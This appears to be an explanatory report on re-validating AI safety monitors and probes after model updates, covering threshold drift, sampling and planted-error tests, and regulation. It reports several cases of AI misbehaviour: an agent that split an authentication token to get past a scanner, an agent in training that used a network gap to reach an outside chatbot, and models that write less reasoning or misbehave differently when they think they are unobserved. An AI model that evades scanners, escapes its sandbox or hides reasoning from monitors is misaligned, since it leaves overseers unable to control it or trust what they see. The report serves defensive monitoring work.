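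A developer could compare test runs with and without the suspicion, but only 40 out of 1,000 runs would lack it. At a 5% misbehaviour rate, just two of those would contain misbehaviour, which is too little to compare. The 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as having more realistic tasks.

A monitor's detection rate can also change with whether the model thinks it is being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor validated on a model that suspects observation might therefore catch a larger share of misbehavior in deployment, if the model no longer suspects it and writes more. But it might catch a smaller share if the model also misbehaves in different ways when it thinks it is unobserved.

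Reading a model's reasoning to count how often it suspects a test has the same weakness as the monitors, because it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. If a later version mentioned tests in only 20% of runs, it might be less suspicious, or it might be writing down less of its reasoning.

OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its own evaluations, along with a shortage of examples of misbehaviour as models become better behaved. Tests that don't require misbehaviour avoid this shortage. For example, experts can list the few possible ways to solve a maths problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. But it is still unclear how well success on such tests predicts whether a monitor will catch real misbehaviour.

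## How to re-validate a signal when the model changes

Re-validating a signal means measuring its quality again on the changed model. The fastest checks take minutes, while labelling new outputs can take weeks, so a developer should start with the fast ones and know what each can miss.

| Step | What it measures | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record what changed | Nothing yet, but it identifies which old measurements are out of date | Whether the signal got worse |
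| Compare scores without labels | Share of cases flagged; for signals that score prompts, also the false-alarm rate at the old threshold | Direction, ranking, precision, calibration, or a change that affects only bad cases |
| Re-score stored labelled cases | Direction, ranking and threshold on those cases | New kinds of error and the new error rate, and therefore precision and calibration in use |
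| Label fresh outputs | Direction, ranking, threshold, precision and calibration | Failures too rare to appear in the sample, or that don't occur during tests |

### Record what changed

Besides the version number, the record should cover the prompt format, the default system message, the reasoning setting, the sampling settings and the exact wording of any confidence question.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* includes such a record for its updates. The Mistral chat update that halved the guardrail's detection rate also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back in the text its attention reaches. The updates from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 also changed position encoding, to let the model accept prompts 16 times as long. The weights changed at the same time, so these changes may not have caused the drift, but a developer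 has to know about them to investigate whether they did.

The developer should also check the software that records the scores. Cacioli's withdrawn result for DeepSeek-R1 came from refusals that the software had logged as confident answers. Reading twenty or thirty of the model's raw responses would probably have exposed the problem.

It's best to do all this before retiring the old model, because some later checks and repairs, such as realigning a probe, need the old model's scores or activations on the same prompts.

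### Compare scores without labels

The developer can now run the same set of prompts through both models and compare the scores. A jump in the share of missing scores or flagged cases is a reason to stop and investigate. If the signal scores prompts, the developer can also use the stored harmless prompts to measure the new false-alarm rate and set a new threshold.

The harmless prompts used to reset a threshold have to resemble the prompts the signal will monitor. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work on two other model families, OLMo-3 and Apertus, in which resetting a threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the harmless inputs resembled those used to validate it. For example, a company whose users are mostly lawyers shouldn't reset its threshold on prompts from programmers.

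A reassuring result at this stage can be badly misleading. When most of version 2's errors were coherent mistakes, the detector flagged nearly as many outputs as the company would have expected, but it now missed half of the errors.

### Re-score stored labelled cases

How much a developer can learn from stored cases depends on what the signal scores. Labels that describe prompts stay valid, so a developer can run the old prompts through the new model and measure directly how well a prompt probe ranks them. If the signal is stated confidence or agreement, the developer can reuse the old questions but needs new answers to them. The new model answers the questions, and a program marks its answers against the key.

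To re-validate its grader for version 2, the company would have to give version 2 the old programming tasks and find out which of the new patches work. Regrading last year's patches from version 1 would not test the grader on version 2's patches. Neither the grader nor the old patches have changed, so the results would be the same apart from any randomness in the grader.

AUROC alone isn't enough at this stage either. Duan also measured the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median loss across all updates was only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection rate. For harmfulness probes, the median losses were 0.024 and 10 points. Each test had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to one or two false alarms, and any single result is noisy. Even so, median detection fell for all four kinds of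 probe.

Stored cases can also include past incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in, but this one often kept trying. When a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked an attempt, the model split the token into two fragments and joined them while the program was running, so the scanner could not detect the whole token.

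OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured failures like this. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. After that, it restored limited access.

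Replays are a natural test for a new model or monitor, but they have weaknesses. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If it misbehaves in only 10 of 20 replays, the monitor has 10 chances to catch it. A collection of incidents also contains only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so a monitor will tend to do better on it than on misbehaviour in general.

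### Label fresh outputs

Only fresh outputs from the new model show which errors it makes now. Suppose the company wants to estimate version 2's detection rate to within m, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is d, the number of errors it needs is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,d(1-d)}{m^2}$$

For a rate near 0.5 and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 96 errors. Version 2 is wrong 2% of the time, so the company would have to label about 4,800 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. At ten minutes each, the labeling would take 800 hours. Halving the margin to 5 points would require four times as many outputs.

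Checking whether the signal has reversed takes far fewer labelled outputs than measuring its detection rate. With 1,000 labelled outputs, the company would find about 20 errors. If the detector caught half of them and flagged 5% of the correct outputs, the estimated AUROC would be 0.725, give or take 0.11. That estimate is too imprecise for safety documentation, but it rules out a reversal because the whole range is above 0.5.

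The labels need checking too. If labellers mistakenly mark 1% of correct code as broken, a thousand outputs will have about 10 false errors alongside the 20 real ones. A second person should review every output marked wrong, which adds about 30 reviews per thousand outputs and removes most of the false errors.

### Sampling by score

The company can reduce the labelling work by sampling more heavily from the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose it collects 10,000 outputs from version 2, of which 200 are wrong. The detector gives each output a score, and most of the errors it misses score just below the threshold. The company divides the outputs into three bands by score and labels a random sample from each.

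| Score band | Outputs | Actual errors | Outputs labelled | Errors found | Each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 590 | 100 | 500 | 85 | 1.18 errors |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 48 | 1.67 errors |
| All others | 8,410 | 20 | 900 | 2 | 9.34 errors |

The detector had flagged 85 of the 135 errors found, a raw detection rate of 63%. Those 135 errors came from 2,000 labelled outputs, a raw error rate of nearly 7%. Both rates are too high because the company deliberately labelled a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones.

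To correct this, the company has to weight each error by the number of outputs it represents. If band h contains N outputs, of which the company labels n and finds k wrong, the band contains about Nk/n errors. The estimated detection rate is the flagged band's share of the total:

$$\hat d = \frac{N_1k_1/n_1}{\sum_h N_hk_h/n_h} = \frac{100}{100+80+19} \approx 50\%$$

The margin is again about 10 points, but this takes 2,000 labels instead of 4,800. The flagged band also provides an estimate of the precision, 17%, to within about 3 points.

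The estimate depends heavily on the two errors found in the lowest band. If the company had found five there, the estimate would have been 44%. Labeling this band is worthwhile even though 900 labels turned up only two errors, because the company would otherwise never discover a kind of error that the detector scores as completely harmless.

The saving also depends on the score being informative below the threshold. If the detector output only yes or no, the company would need about 3,400 labels, even if it divided them between flagged and unflagged outputs in the best way.

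OpenAI uses a related idea in LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. With any selection method, a developer has to know each example's chance of being selected to estimate a rate from the selected examples.

### Planted errors

Even careful sampling may not find enough cases of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 outputs, finding 96 cases by random sampling would take about 960,000 labels. Developers therefore create examples by editing outputs or instructing a model to misbehave.

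Re-validation results depend heavily on how developers generate the test attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested a monitor on synthetic transcripts of AI agents causing harm. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. In a test with 500 successful attacks, the number missed would range from 1 to 115.

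Those methods may not reproduce what a real model does. A company could plant bugs in version 2's correct patches, which would at least preserve version 2's style. But a planted bug usually resembles a careless slip in otherwise sensible code, whereas version 2's remaining errors mostly come from a coherent misunderstanding of what the code is for, which is much harder to plant. Anthropic's command classifier also missed a larger share of real cases than of synthetic ones, though the two sets involved different misbehaviour.

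Planted errors are more useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses than for showing that it has none. Missing a planted error that the new model could plausibly make gives the developer something to fix, but catching every planted error shows much less, because the model's own errors may look different. It helps to generate the errors by several methods and report the result for each separately, along with the result on any real cases. The AI Security Institute considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic transcripts represent harmful activity in deployment.

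### Which changes should trigger re-validation

Duan recommends re-validating activation probes after any fine-tuning, including training small adapters. After quantization, Duan suggests quick spot checks rather than no checks, because a few probes got noticeably worse.

Those recommendations are based mainly on AUROC, so they may call for too little checking of thresholds. Shire and Kim cite a study of pruning, another kind of compression, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. In that study, pruning two of every four weights lowered the share of prompts a probe flagged at a fixed threshold. Checking the false-alarm rate on stored prompts takes little effort, so it's worth doing after any change to the weights.

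How far an update moves the threshold may also depend on the starting model. In the concurrent work on OLMo-3 and Apertus, updating a model that had already been post-trained moved the threshold less than updating a base model did. The Mistral chat update is a clear counterexample, so this pattern does not justify lighter checks for routine updates to a chat model.

Some changes should count as updates even though they don't alter the weights. Turning on reasoning, adding a system message or rewording the confidence question can all change a signal. Giving the model longer tasks can too, as with OpenAI's persistent model, whose actions could look acceptable individually even when the whole sequence did not. A new group of users can also bring kinds of error that were rare before.

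A company that rents a model from another developer may not hear about every change, but it can track the share of outputs its detector flags each day. If a coding assistant produces 1,000 outputs a day and the detector normally flags 6.5% of them, the daily count would almost always fall between about 42 and 88 if it varied only by chance. Real traffic varies more than this, so the company should set its limits from past weeks. It should investigate any count outside those limits, although a count inside them doesn't show that the detector still works.

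### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with dozens of probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan's predictor ranks them by expected loss. When only 30% of the combinations of probe and update could be checked, using the predictor to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did.

For comparison, choosing 30% of the models at random would find about 30% of the large drops. Skipping all the quantized models and choosing at random among the fine-tuned ones would find about 44%, so a developer can get part of the benefit from this simple rule.

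Most of the predictor's accuracy comes from simple facts such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's target. With these alone, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual losses. Adding measurements of the probe and the old model's activations raised the correlation to 0.70.

But the predictor barely beat a table of averages on a language model absent from its training data. A company moving to an unfamiliar model family is in this position, and probably most needs a warning.

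The predictor also predicts only losses of AUROC, not threshold drift. Duan describes its role as "triage, not certification", which seems right. It can rank probes for testing, but a low predicted loss doesn't justify leaving a probe untested indefinitely.

### What laboratories and regulators require

The AI Security Institute, citing documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says that developers report testing their monitors with synthetic attacks. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra also compares the model's monitorability with its predecessor's, so OpenAI measured at least this property again for the new model.

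OpenAI evaluates its internal monitoring with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. The audits come closest to labelling fresh outputs, because they use current models' real behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the research, staff use and public release stages of a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before release. For its most capable models, it also reviews past alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

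The same report describes an incident on September 20, when an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking at the case three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. Despite that delay, the incident would have counted as a success in a test of detection alone.

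A review of safeguards could well include measuring each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates on the new model, but no laboratory or regulator seems to have published a rule requiring this for every new model. The closest statements are more general. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies commonly specify when and how often to evaluate models, but testing a model's capabilities is different from testing its monitor.

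Regulation of frontier models has a similar gap. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has mapped its controls to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the EU code agree to update a model's risk report if further training materially changes its capabilities. If the report relies on a monitor, that update would be a good time to retest it. But a small fine-tune could move a probe's threshold without changing the model's capabilities, and so without triggering an update.

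US rules for medical devices show what a more specific requirement could look like. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For a device that uses AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but a change outside the plan may need one.

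This arrangement makes the manufacturer decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. An AI developer could do the same for a monitor by writing down the test cases, the lowest acceptable detection rate and what will happen if the monitor falls short. The comparison is limited because the FDA's plans cover specific changes to a device with a defined purpose, while a new general-purpose model can differ from the old one in ways nobody listed beforehand.

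### Is full re-validation too slow?

Developers can reasonably object that they release updates too often to label thousands of outputs each time. Labeling may also take longer than ten minutes per output. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* spent more than two and a half hours on each mathematical solution, and at that pace 2,000 outputs would take over 5,000 hours.

Delaying a release also does harm when the new model is better. In the example with coherent mistakes, 40 errors per thousand outputs get past the detector with version 1, compared with 10 with version 2. If the company produced 1,000 outputs a day and kept version 1 for two extra weeks to finish labelling, about 420 more errors would reach the product. For ordinary coding errors, it would be better to release version 2 and label its outputs afterwards.

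This argument depends on knowing that version 2 is better, and on missed errors being roughly as harmful as before. It fails for a monitor meant to stop an agent from leaking data or escaping its sandbox, because a single miss could do more harm than hundreds of missed bugs. For such a monitor, the developer should measure the detection rate before giving the model wide access, and much of the evidence will have to come from planted cases and replays. OpenAI's limited release of its long-running model was a compromise that produced real cases while few people were using the model.

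Labelling can also take less extra work than it first appears. Reviewers already check flagged outputs as part of their normal work, so in the sampling example the company needs only 1,500 extra labels, or 250 hours at ten minutes each. That is still a lot for a small company, but large developers already spend heavily on monitoring, and it would make little sense for them to skimp on checking whether it works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced last summer has a compute overhead of about 20%.

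A tiered approach therefore seems better than full re-validation every time or none. For every update, the company could record the changes, compare scores and re-score stored cases. After any fine-tuning, it could also label about 1,000 fresh outputs to rule out a reversal. It could then collect the remaining labels during the first weeks of use, with a lower threshold in the meantime so that reviewers see more of the doubtful cases. If the updates are small and frequent, it may have to pool labels from several versions, although a good average could then hide one bad version.

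The company may never reach the last tier. The quick checks can all pass even when the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, and the company may already be preparing version 3 by the time anyone has labelled enough outputs to notice. A fixed deadline would help. If no one has measured the detection rate again by then, the company would stop using the old figure in its safety documentation.
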